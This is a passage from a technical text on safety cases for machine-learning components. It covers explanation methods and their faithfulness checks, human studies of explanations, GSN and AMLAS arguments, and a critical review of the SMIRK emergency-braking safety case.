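At least five items change in each counterfactual, which Jia and colleagues interpret as robustness for this patient. They acknowledge that one patient is not enough to show the model is robust. Even for her, the search only shows that five changes are enough to reverse the prediction, and the program may have missed a smaller set. For a small enough network, a formal verification solver might determine whether a smaller set exists. The same three changes appear in every counterfactual, and all three depend on what doctors do.

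### Where the results enter the safety argument

Jia and colleagues drew the safety argument as a tree. The top claim is that the model meets the requirement for timely predictions. The claims below it cover the data, the choice of model, the training, and the verification and validation of the result.

Explanations support three of the lower claims. The influential training examples support the claim that the training took account of the safety requirement. The feature ranking supports the claim that the model's predictions have a valid clinical basis, and the counterfactuals support the claim that the model is robust. For the feature ranking and the counterfactuals, the argument includes a further claim that the explanation method was reasonable. This is good practice, because otherwise a reviewer might accept a heatmap or ranking without asking why the team chose that method.

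Jia and colleagues did not develop the tree's branches on data quality and on whether the software was built correctly, and the branches on training and robustness need more evidence. They see no role for explanations in checking the software and recommend ordinary methods such as code analysis and traceability instead. They conclude that explanations are a valuable part of the safety case but "are not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". The model had not been used on patients, and they say that such a model would often need clinical trials first.

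The study shows how to fit explanations into a safety argument and acknowledges the gaps. It provides weaker evidence that explanations make a model safer, because it doesn't measure whether the explained model would lead to better decisions or fewer failed removals.

### Comparing a full scene with its parts

Hu and Prakash propose a more automatic test. A computer generates a realistic street scene, and the model makes predictions about it. The computer then renders selected regions of interest, such as a wheelchair user or a parked van, without the surrounding clutter. The model makes predictions for these regions, alone and in combination, and engineers look for differences between the predictions. They can also vary the light, shadows, weather and road surface to find the conditions in which the model goes wrong.

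Hu and Prakash propose a measure called context accuracy for the separate regions. It uses mean average precision, a common score for object detectors that combines precision and recall. They suggest using the same pictures to compare the model before and after quantisation.

The test could expose the fault involving the hospital paving. If the detector finds the wheelchair user in the full scene but not when she appears alone, it may have been relying on the surroundings. But it may also have failed because a person on a blank background looks unlike anything in the training pictures. The team could investigate by placing her in front of several other realistic backgrounds. Some use of context is desirable, since a pair of legs below a parked van probably belongs to a pedestrian.

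Hu and Prakash want to cover every combination of regions, which is practical only for simple scenes. A scene with ten objects has 1,023 combinations, or 20,460 pictures if the team tries each in 20 lighting and weather conditions. At 30 pictures a second, the model can process these in about 11 minutes. For a single scene with 20 objects, the same test would require about 21 million pictures and take eight days.

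Hu and Prakash say the procedure would allow full traceability from requirement to validation. It could connect a requirement about wheelchairs to a set of generated scenes and their results, but engineers can already do that with ordinary test pictures. The link from the training data to the weights would still be missing. They also offer no measured evidence that the test finds faults that other tests miss, or that context accuracy predicts how a model performs on real roads.

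### SAFEXPLAIN's car, train and spacecraft

More practical work has come from SAFEXPLAIN, a project the European Union funded from 2022 to 2025. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center led six partners, who built demonstrators for cars, trains and spacecraft.

*SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research website, describes three kinds of check that the project developed for a model's predictions. The first detects input unlike the training data, such as a dog in front of a system trained only on people. The second assesses whether the model is reliable even on familiar input. The third detects pictures with too little information for a reliable answer, for example because objects overlap. These checks are useful, but they mainly indicate when to distrust a prediction and don't explain how the model arrived at it, so "explainable"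 has a broader meaning here than in the ventilator study.

The partners also designed different system architectures depending on whether the model only provides extra information, takes part in managing safety, or performs the safety function itself. In July 2025 they presented a small shared demonstrator. *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (insideHPC, 2025) describes it as a system in which AI influences decisions but does not make them alone.

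SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes the car demonstrator, which runs in CARLA, a driving simulator. One component detects lanes and objects, and another uses fixed rules to decide when to brake or warn of a collision. A supervising component monitors the quality of the detections and looks for anomalies. An overlay on the picture shows detections, warnings and the state of the system. An engineer could use the overlay to find out whether a late stop was caused by a missed object or by the braking rules, but would need another method to find out why the network missed the object.

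The Spanish research centre IKERLAN worked on detecting obstacles on the track and at train doors. AIoDP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* explains that the team simulated the inputs and outputs to avoid buying expensive equipment. The team hoped that explanations would help with certification and with diagnosing faults during operation, but the article gives no results to support this.

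In the space demonstrator, led by the Italian company AIKO, a spacecraft approaches a satellite to dock with it, and a network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from camera images. AIoDP's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* (2023) explains that this is difficult because the images are grey and low in resolution, the light changes, and the background may be black space or the Earth. In a live simulation, the team added sensor noise, delayed some images and disturbed the model. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected every anomaly the team introduced, while another part of the system kept checking whether docking was feasible.

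That is encouraging, but the account gives neither the number of anomalies nor the rate of false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would also detect every anomaly. The team also knew which disturbances it would introduce, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the monitor would detect unexpected ones.

The project has published much of its work so that other engineers can build on it. The middleware package includes simplified examples from all three fields, which SAFEXPLAIN (2025) calls "toy" examples. exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) lists situations for testing each kind of system. The project plan on CORDIS included reviews by certification experts inside and outside the project. CORDIS reported that, by March 2024, relevant organisations had assessed the proposed development process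 positively. A favourable review of the process does not amount to approval of a train or car that uses it.

### Other uses in industry

PINEBERRY's *Graphical Introduction to eXplainable AI Techniques for Space Applications* (2025), funded by the European Space Agency (ESA), summarises a catalogue of explanation methods for engineers who find it hard to trust AI in space operations. A catalogue can help a team choose a method and record the reasons for its choice, the part of the argument that the ventilator study made explicit.

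ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2025) describes a project on protecting spacecraft guidance from manipulated inputs. An attacker might alter a camera image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misjudge the distance to another spacecraft. One of the project's two scenarios uses a network that estimates position at close range, as in the SAFEXPLAIN demonstrator. Explanations could help detect an attack if the altered image changes which pixels affect the estimate. The safety claim is that the system detects manipulated images in time to stop the approach. Engineers can test this claim directly, unlike the claim that a ranking looks sensible to experts, by counting how many attacks the system detects and how often it raises a false alarm.

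## Checking whether an explanation deserves to count

An explanation can look sensible without reflecting what the model computed. Suppose the pedestrian detector relies on the hospital's paving to detect wheelchair users, but the heatmap program tends to highlight anything with a sharp outline. The map will then highlight the wheelchair, and a reviewer will conclude that the detector has learned to recognise wheelchairs. This is worse than having no map, because it gives the team a reason to stop looking for errors in what the detector learned.

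Such a map lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions. A team therefore needs to use several checks and know how each can go wrong.

### Randomising the weights

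One check is to destroy what a network has learned and see whether its explanations change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first. After each step they redrew the heatmaps used to explain the network's outputs and compared them with the originals.

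Heatmaps based on the plain gradient changed a great deal. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, gives cleaner heatmaps, but these barely changed. Its heatmap of a bird looked much the same whether or not the network could still recognise birds. An edge detector, a simple program that draws the outlines in a photograph without using a network, produced very similar pictures.

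Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as supporting the answer, although the network had learned nothing about what zeros look like.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute how much this test proves. They point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. They added rectangles and circles to some of the pictures, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed clearly from those for a random network.

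Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test's scoring is flawed because it favors maps that stop resembling the originals. A method that produced pure noise would therefore score extremely well. Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on this test, clearly beat several gradient methods when the researchers covered the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, report that the conclusions for images do not carry over directly to text.

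These critics still accept that an explanation must depend on the model. If a method fails the test, the team should repeat it on pictures that contain several objects before rejecting the method. Passing the test rules out only a crude fault. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same tests to detectors, which process street scenes that usually contain many objects. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, compares its results with control conditions. A map of random noise would be a useful control, because it would show how well a worthless explanation can score.

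### Deleting what the explanation says matters

In a deletion test, the team hides the parts of a picture in the order in which the explanation ranks them. If the ranking is right, the detection score should fall quickly. *LAYER* (2025), a study of images from patients with back pain, summarises the fall as an area:

area = (1/K) × Σ ½(dₖ₋₁ + dₖ), for k from 1 to K

Here K is the number of parts, d₀ is the score for the full picture and dₖ is the score after hiding the first k parts. A smaller area is better.

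The earlier picture of the wheelchair user outside the hospital can be divided into the paving, the wheelchair user, a wall and the sky. Hiding the wall or the sky has no effect. One heatmap ranks the paving first and the wheelchair user second, and a rival heatmap reverses that order. The team hides each part with a grey patch and gets the same invented scores as in the Shapley value calculation. It then repeats the test with realistic replacements, using tarmac for the paving and empty pavement for the wheelchair user.

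| | Grey patches | Realistic replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing hidden | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score with the paving hidden | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Score with the wheelchair user hidden | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Score with both hidden | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area if the paving ranks first | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Area if the wheelchair user ranks first | 0.33 | 0.21 |

With grey patches, ranking the paving first gives scores of 0.90, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The area is (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10)/4 = 0.25, so the map that ranks the paving first does better on the test. With realistic replacements, the other map does better. The detector's training data included no street with a large grey rectangle across it, so the first test mostly measured its response to the rectangle. Shapley values computed with grey patches would be wrong for the same reason. They give the paving a value of 0.55, which falls to 0.05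 with realistic replacements.

Binder and colleagues reduce this problem by covering each region with a blurred copy of itself. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes another approach, which is to remove the highlighted pixels from all the training pictures and train a new model on them. The altered pictures are familiar to the new model, but it is not the model being explained. If the original relied on the paving, a new model trained without it might learn to recognise wheelchairs and do just as well, which would wrongly suggest that the paving had never mattered. Photographing the same person on several real surfaces is probably the most convincing test for the detector.

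Even with realistic pictures, two reasonable deletion measures can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares sufficiency, the fall in the score when only the highlighted part remains, with comprehensiveness, the fall when only that part is missing. A good explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness by these definitions.

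Suppose a full picture scores 0.90. The wheelchair alone scores 0.60, and everything except the wheelchair scores 0.80. The person alone scores 0.30, and everything except the person scores 0.60. Sufficiency favours an explanation that highlights the wheelchair, because keeping only the wheelchair lowers the score by 0.30, while keeping only the person lowers it by 0.60. Comprehensiveness favours one that highlights the person, because removing the person lowers the score by 0.30, while removing the wheelchair lowers it by only 0.10.

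Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of measure. In a safety case, the claim can often determine which measure to use. To show that the detector doesn't need the hospital's paving, the team should remove the paving. To show that a wheelchair user is enough for a detection anywhere, it should keep the wheelchair user and change everything else. The team should choose the measure before it sees the results, because otherwise it could report whichever measure gives the more flattering result.

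### Planted faults, agreement and repeatability

Usually nobody knows the correct explanation for a model's output, but a team can create a test case where the correct explanation is known. For example, it could train a deliberately faulty detector by pasting a small yellow square into every training picture that contains a wheelchair user. If the detector misses wheelchair users when the square is removed, it must have relied on the square, and a faithful heatmap should highlight the square. The team should also make heatmaps for a sound detector to find out how often the method wrongly indicates a fault.

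Yona and Greenfeld ran this kind of test with added shapes, and both methods they tried passed. A yellow square is easy to find, though, because it is small and the engineers know what to look for. A harder test would plant a subtler fault, such as a slight colour cast, and ask reviewers to find it without telling them which detector is faulty.

Teams may also compare several explanation methods. According to Binder and colleagues, the maps from different methods tend to differ significantly, so a team that reports only one may have picked the one it preferred. Agreement can also be misleading. Adebayo and colleagues cite a result that, for some ReLU networks, two well-known methods are mathematically equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, so agreement between these three would count as only one piece of evidence. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that this multiplication also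 carries the image's structure into the map, whatever the model's weights, so methods that use it may agree because they all reproduce the image's outlines.

Repeatability is easier to measure. The team can rerun the explanation program with a different random seed, make tiny changes to the picture, or retrain the model. If the program assigns 70% of the importance to the wheelchair user in one run and 40% in the next, its maps can't support a claim that most of the importance lies there.

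The quality of explanations can also vary between places. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. At one hospital, the explanations were more reliable for one group of surgeons than for another, scoring 0.54 against 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. At a second hospital the groups scored the same, and at a third the difference was reversed (0.58 against 0.63). A developer who checked the explanations at only one hospital would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

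An explanation can be repeatable without being faithful, since an edge detector draws the same outlines every time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, therefore calls for at least one randomisation result and recommends measuring both faithfulness and stability. It also calls for authors to state which known weaknesses of their method could apply.

### What explanations do for the people who read them

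A faithful explanation still has to help somebody make a better decision. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in which 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. They first worked without AI, then with predictions from a standard model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half also saw heatmaps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

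Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | up 2.9 points | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points | down 9.1 points |

With the biased models, the estimated benefit of the heatmaps was about 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may have helped a little, but they fell far short of undoing the harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) uses the 9.1-point fall to argue for verifying models instead of explaining them. But the fall was larger without heatmaps, so the study shows that the explanations were inadequate, not that they were harmful.

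These heatmaps did reveal the fault by highlighting irrelevant features of the X-ray, such as low bone density, but the clinicians did not draw the right conclusion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased, which may be one reason. Engineers who are looking for faults and can compare hundreds of maps may do better, but this study didn't test that.

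The benefit of explanations is small when averaged over many experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles and found that adding explanations to AI predictions improved people's performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be an improvement of 0.9 points. The improvement was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest.

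Experiments with specialists fit this pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and then only to 88.5% with heatmaps. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) describes ten clinicians who estimated foetal age from ultrasound images. Predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, and explanations reduced it to 14.3, not a significant change. Some clinicians did worse with explanations, although confidence rose on average.

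For safety, the effect of explanations when the model is wrong matters more than their average effect. A study in Nature Medicine in August 2026 tested nearly 800 people on pictures of skin conditions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by Columbia DBMI, the department of the study's lead author, Orson Xu, reports that explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors resisted the wrong advice much better, but deferred to it more if they saw it before forming their own opinion. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that doctors did best with a prediction and no explanation.

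*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students in which misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it. However, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions a study in which explanations helped clinicians both to accept correct recommendations and to reject incorrect ones.

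The difference may lie partly in whether people can learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people who worked with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. With explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, though that estimate was uncertain. No study had varied the feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. If feedback is the cause, explanations are less likely to help a pilot who rarely finds out whether rejected advice was correct. Engineers are better placed to get feedback, because they can change the model and test it again.

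If a safety case relies on users noticing errors, the trial has to include wrong outputs and count how many the users accept, with and without explanations. Asking users what they want isn't enough. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians in which 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

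### Is explanation necessary?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that a separate explanation cannot match the model on every input, because one that did would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and users don't know which. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so nobody has to check whether a separate one is faithful to it.

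Rudin's advice works only if a readable model can do the job well enough. She thinks this is often true when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age and blood pressure, and the developers put in the effort. In the ventilator study, however, the neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression and a decision tree. Rudin could reply that the researchers had tried only simple readable models. Her position is harder to defend for camera images. She has helped develop networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, and Nicolson and colleagues used a model of this type. The clinicians in their study could see the comparisons but gained no significant benefit from them.

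In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued instead that current explanation methods are too unreliable for judging individual decisions, and that rigorous validation, including tests at other hospitals, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Doctors already rely on this kind of evidence when they prescribe paracetamol, because trials show that it works although researchers still don't fully understand how.

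Relying on validation alone works only if the validation data expose the dangerous faults. Testing the pedestrian detector in another town would probably expose its reliance on the hospital's paving. The best argument against relying on validation alone is the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. Tests at other hospitals would probably have missed the rule, since their records would contain the same pattern. A clinical trial in which the model decided who went home might reveal it, but only by putting patients at risk.

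Others hold that explanations are essential. *Artificial intelligence in respiratory medicine* maintains that a lung specialist must understand the physiological reasons for an AI's warning to act on it with confidence. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* considers explanations critical in poorer countries, where doctors often lack the tests to confirm a diagnosis. These views are right only if explanations are faithful and help doctors tell good advice from bad, and the experiments give little support for the second condition. A doctor who has no other test also has less to check the explanation against, and may be in a similar position to the lay people in the skin study.

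The dispute matters less if engineers use explanations to search for faults. Suppose a heatmap suggests that the detector relies on paving to recognise wheelchair users. The engineers can photograph wheelchair users away from paving and count how many the detector misses. If the heatmap was right, this test proves the fault, and the safety case no longer depends on the heatmap. An unfaithful heatmap would waste only a few days. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends this kind of use, including comparing the main factors behind correct and incorrect predictions to find the causes of common failures.

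Using a heatmap to claim that the detector has no such fault is much riskier, because an unfaithful map could hide the fault and no failed test would reveal the mistake. Explanations therefore need the strongest checks when they suggest that nothing is wrong. They are not necessary for every model, least of all for a low-risk one such as Collins's altitude network.

### Evidence from inside the network

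A heatmap concerns one picture, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of a network do across many inputs. They look for features, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that stand for something recognisable, such as a wheel. They also look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a step of the computation. A circuit that recognised wheelchairs would supply much of the missing traceability, because a reviewer could follow the requirement to an identifiable part of the model.

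*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets three conditions for a useful explanation of this kind. It must be faithful to the computation, simple enough for people to inspect, and broad enough to hold for examples beyond those researchers used to find it. These conditions conflict. The features in a tidy list may have no influence on the model's behaviour, while a faithful circuit may be too large to understand. A circuit may also work on one part of a benchmark and fail elsewhere.

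The main advantage of working inside the network is that engineers can intervene. Suppose they find a feature that is active when hospital paving is in view. They set it to zero and run the detector on 1,000 pictures of wheelchair users outside the hospital. In this invented example, the detection rate falls from 99% to 62%, but removing other features of similar strength leaves it at 98%. This is good evidence that the detector relies on the paving. If the rate had not fallen, the engineers would have learned less, because the network may also represent the paving in other features. The intervention can also put the network into a state that no real picture would produce, the same problem as with the grey patch.

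Some newer systems describe a network's internal numbers in ordinary language, which makes the descriptions easy to read and therefore easy to believe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on such a description must be able to refute it, and that the describing system must not have been able to adapt to the check during training. For example, engineers could use the description to predict what will happen when they change a particular feature, then make the change and see whether the prediction holds. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also proposes sanity checks to keep researchers from relying on unfaithful descriptions of single neurons.

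This research gives safety engineers new ways to find faults and confirm their causes, but using it as direct evidence that a model meets a strict requirement is much harder. If a circuit accounted for 95% of the pedestrian detector's correct detections, the result would be scientifically impressive but would leave the other 5% unexplained, and the requirement allows the detector to miss only 0.1% of pedestrians.

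## Assembling the safety case and judging it

Test results, proofs, explanations and audit records are each only partial evidence of whether a model is safe. Engineers combine them in an argument for the safety claim, and somebody else checks the argument.

### Drawing the argument

Many industries draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes joined by arrows. A rectangle contains a goal, a claim that needs support. A parallelogram contains a strategy, the reasoning that divides a goal into smaller ones. A circle contains a solution, a reference to evidence. Other shapes add context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a part the team hasn't finished.

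A small argument for the pedestrian detector might contain these elements, from top to bottom:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The detector finds at least 99.9% of pedestrians 5 to 50 metres ahead |
| Context for goal 1 | City streets, by day, in dry weather or rain |
| Assumption for goal 1 | Safety engineers derived the 99.9% correctly from the hazard |
| Strategy | Apply the limit to dry weather and rain separately |
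| Goal 2, under the strategy | The detector finds at least 99.9% in dry weather |
| Solution for goal 2 | Report of the dry-weather test |
| Goal 3, under the strategy | The detector finds at least 99.9% in rain |
| Solution for goal 3 | Report of the rain test |

The strategy works because the context allows only dry weather and rain, so goal 1 must be true if goals 2 and 3 are. If the team later added fog to the context, a reader could see that no goal covered it.

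The test reports are design evidence and directly support goals 2 and 3. Process evidence, such as records showing that the developers never opened the test set and that nobody removed pictures from it, gives a reader reason to believe the rain report. Engineers present the argument for that confidence separately and attach it to the arrow between the goal and the report, at a black square called an assurance claim point. In the invented audit of the detector, this argument would have failed because an engineer's program had removed 3,000 pedestrians from the rain test.

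If the team drew the access records as another solution under goal 3, a reader might mistake them for further evidence that the detector works in rain.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method for assuring machine learning, AMLAS, provides a ready-made GSN pattern for each stage of the work, with blanks for the details of the project. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define 34 artifacts, with letters from A to HH. Twelve of them are the six blank patterns (F, I, R, W, BB and GG) and the six completed arguments (G, K, T, Y, CC and HH). The other 22 provide the content:

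| Stage and claim | Artifacts | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope: the component meets the safety requirements assigned to it | System safety requirements (A); descriptions of the environment (B), system (C) and component (D); requirements assigned to the component (E) | Define the claim |
| 2. Requirements: the model's requirements capture the intent of the component's | Model requirements (H), results of validating them (J) | Direct support |
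| 3. Data: the data requirements are adequate | Data requirements (L), report justifying them (M) | Confidence |
| 3. Data: the data meet those requirements | Development data (N), internal test data (O), verification data (P), data generation log (Q), data validation results (S) | Confidence |
| 4. Learning: the team developed the model suitably, and it passes internal tests | Development log (U), the model (V), internal test results (X) | Confidence |
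| 5. Verification: the model meets its requirements on data its developers have not seen | Verification results (Z) | Direct support |
| 5. Verification: the check was independent and the method suitable | Verification log (AA) | Confidence |
| 6. Deployment: the component meets its requirements inside the system | Operational scenarios (EE), integration test results (FF) | Direct support |
| 6. Deployment: the system copes with the model's mistakes | Log of erroneous behaviour (DD) | Identifies the mistakes to handle |

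Hawkins and colleagues attach the data and learning arguments to the main argument at assurance claim points. Bad data can invalidate a good test result, even though good data doesn't guarantee a safe model.

They also describe choosing verification data to try to break the model. The verification team looks for realistic but difficult combinations of conditions, such as fog and ice with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road, and hides these examples from the developers.

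The second stage is easy to get wrong. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stop sign detector that must find a sign in 95% of the pictures taken within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of pictures, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The paper then translates these requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector that missed 10% of the signs and made no other mistakes could score 0.90 and still fail the first requirement. The paper does ask the developer to justify the threshold by showing that the three original requirements hold, but testing each of them separately would be simpler.

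The 2025 version also revises the deployment stage, which now includes a log of assumptions about the target computer and a report on whether they hold. The total number of artifacts rises to 36. In both versions, the argument assumes that the system's safety engineers have already identified the right requirements. AMLAS therefore produces a safety case for a component, and the developer needs a wider one for the whole car.

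### Burton's four categories of evidence

AMLAS organises evidence by the stage of work that produces it. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, instead organises it by where it acts in the chain of events that leads to harm. Too few training pictures of half-hidden people, for example, may leave a model with a weakness. A particular picture exposes the weakness, the model misses someone, and the rest of the system fails to compensate. Burton distinguishes four categories of evidence:

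1. Direct measurements of how often the whole system fails.
2. Studies of the model's weaknesses, such as which conditions cause errors, whether errors come in runs, and how small changes to the input affect the output.
3. Measures that catch errors during operation, such as a comparison with radar.
4. Measures taken during design, such as better training data or a narrower set of operating conditions.

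Burton argues that no single category of evidence is normally enough. Tests of the whole system can't cover every situation, so engineers need to know the model's weaknesses to judge what the tests may have missed. A list of weaknesses doesn't show how many errors the rest of the system will catch. Engineers also need new measurements to show that a design change worked.

The following invented figures show how the categories combine. In 10,000 encounters, the detector misses a pedestrian 8 times, 5 because of raindrops on the lens and 3 because the pedestrian is half hidden. A radar check catches 90% of the raindrop misses but only 20% of the others, which leaves 0.5 + 2.4 = 2.9 dangerous misses. Removing every raindrop miss would lower the total only to 2.4, while halving the misses of half-hidden people would lower it to 1.7. The team should therefore collect more pictures of half-hidden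 people, then repeat the measurements.

Burton puts explanation methods in the second category. He thinks that they may not directly measure anything that leads to a failure, but that they can strengthen other analyses, for instance when engineers use heatmaps to find out why a model failed on certain pictures.

### SMIRK, a complete public example

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. An exception is the case for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a Swedish project in which a research institute and several companies produced all 34 AMLAS artifacts. Borg and colleagues believe it is the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors.

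SMIRK's radar detects any object that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network with about 7.5 million parameters then looks for a pedestrian in the camera picture. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compresses that part of the picture and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike the training data, so SMIRK doesn't brake. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent "ghost braking", which is emergency braking for something that isn't a pedestrian.

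The team limited the operating conditions to a country road on a clear day, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line. They generated data with eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios, and five plain shapes, such as cubes and cones, each in 20 scenarios. Three figures went into the development data, two into the internal test data and three into the verification data, so no figure appeared in more than one set. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification, and reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification.

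The verification data contained 208,884 pictures and gave these results:

| Requirement | Limit in the test | Pedestrian network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
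| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian network alone made too many false detections, but adding the anomaly detector brought the rate below the limit. The team then ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with plain shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is enough to show that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe in its stated conditions.

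The SMIRK team acknowledges gaps in its safety case. The simulator contains only what the team put there, so the system encountered very few objects that it could mistake for a person. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Process evidence was also lost because the company partners worried about liability, and the team removed most of the record of which partner had done what. The team warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

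The SMIRK safety case includes no explanations of the model's outputs, so it could be evidence that a sound safety case doesn't need them. However, it covers only a simulator, and a careful reviewer would find faults in it.

### How an assessor would review the case

An assessor should look first for missing assumptions and unsupported numbers. SMIRK's 93% requirement comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues write that they validated it in a feasibility study and in the system tests, but those tests showed only that SMIRK could achieve the figure. They did not show that missing up to 7% of pedestrians is acceptable. The requirements also apply only after the radar has detected an object, so the safety case assumes that the radar detects every pedestrian.

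The next step is to compare each result with the exact wording of its claim. The written requirement is that 99% of five-picture runs contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain two or more. The test allowed up to 3%, so the result with the anomaly detector, 2.3%, passes the test but fails the requirement. Similarly, the "correct detections" figure is a share of all pictures, including those with no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%.

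SMIRK passed a pedestrian scenario if it began to brake, but in two of the 25 such scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s. SMIRK always brakes with full force, but the car hit the person at 15.99 m/s. Assuming a running speed of 3 m/s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 6 m/s. An assessor should ask why the brakes had almost no effect.

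The most serious problem is counter-evidence that the paper does not discuss. The verification data contained one adult man, a construction worker, and the pedestrian network alone missed him in 54 pictures. Adding the anomaly detector raised his misses to 2,600, or 3.8% of his pictures. For the adult woman, misses rose only from 74 to 87. The man accounts for 92% of the misses that the detector added, and every added miss was within 50 metres of the car.

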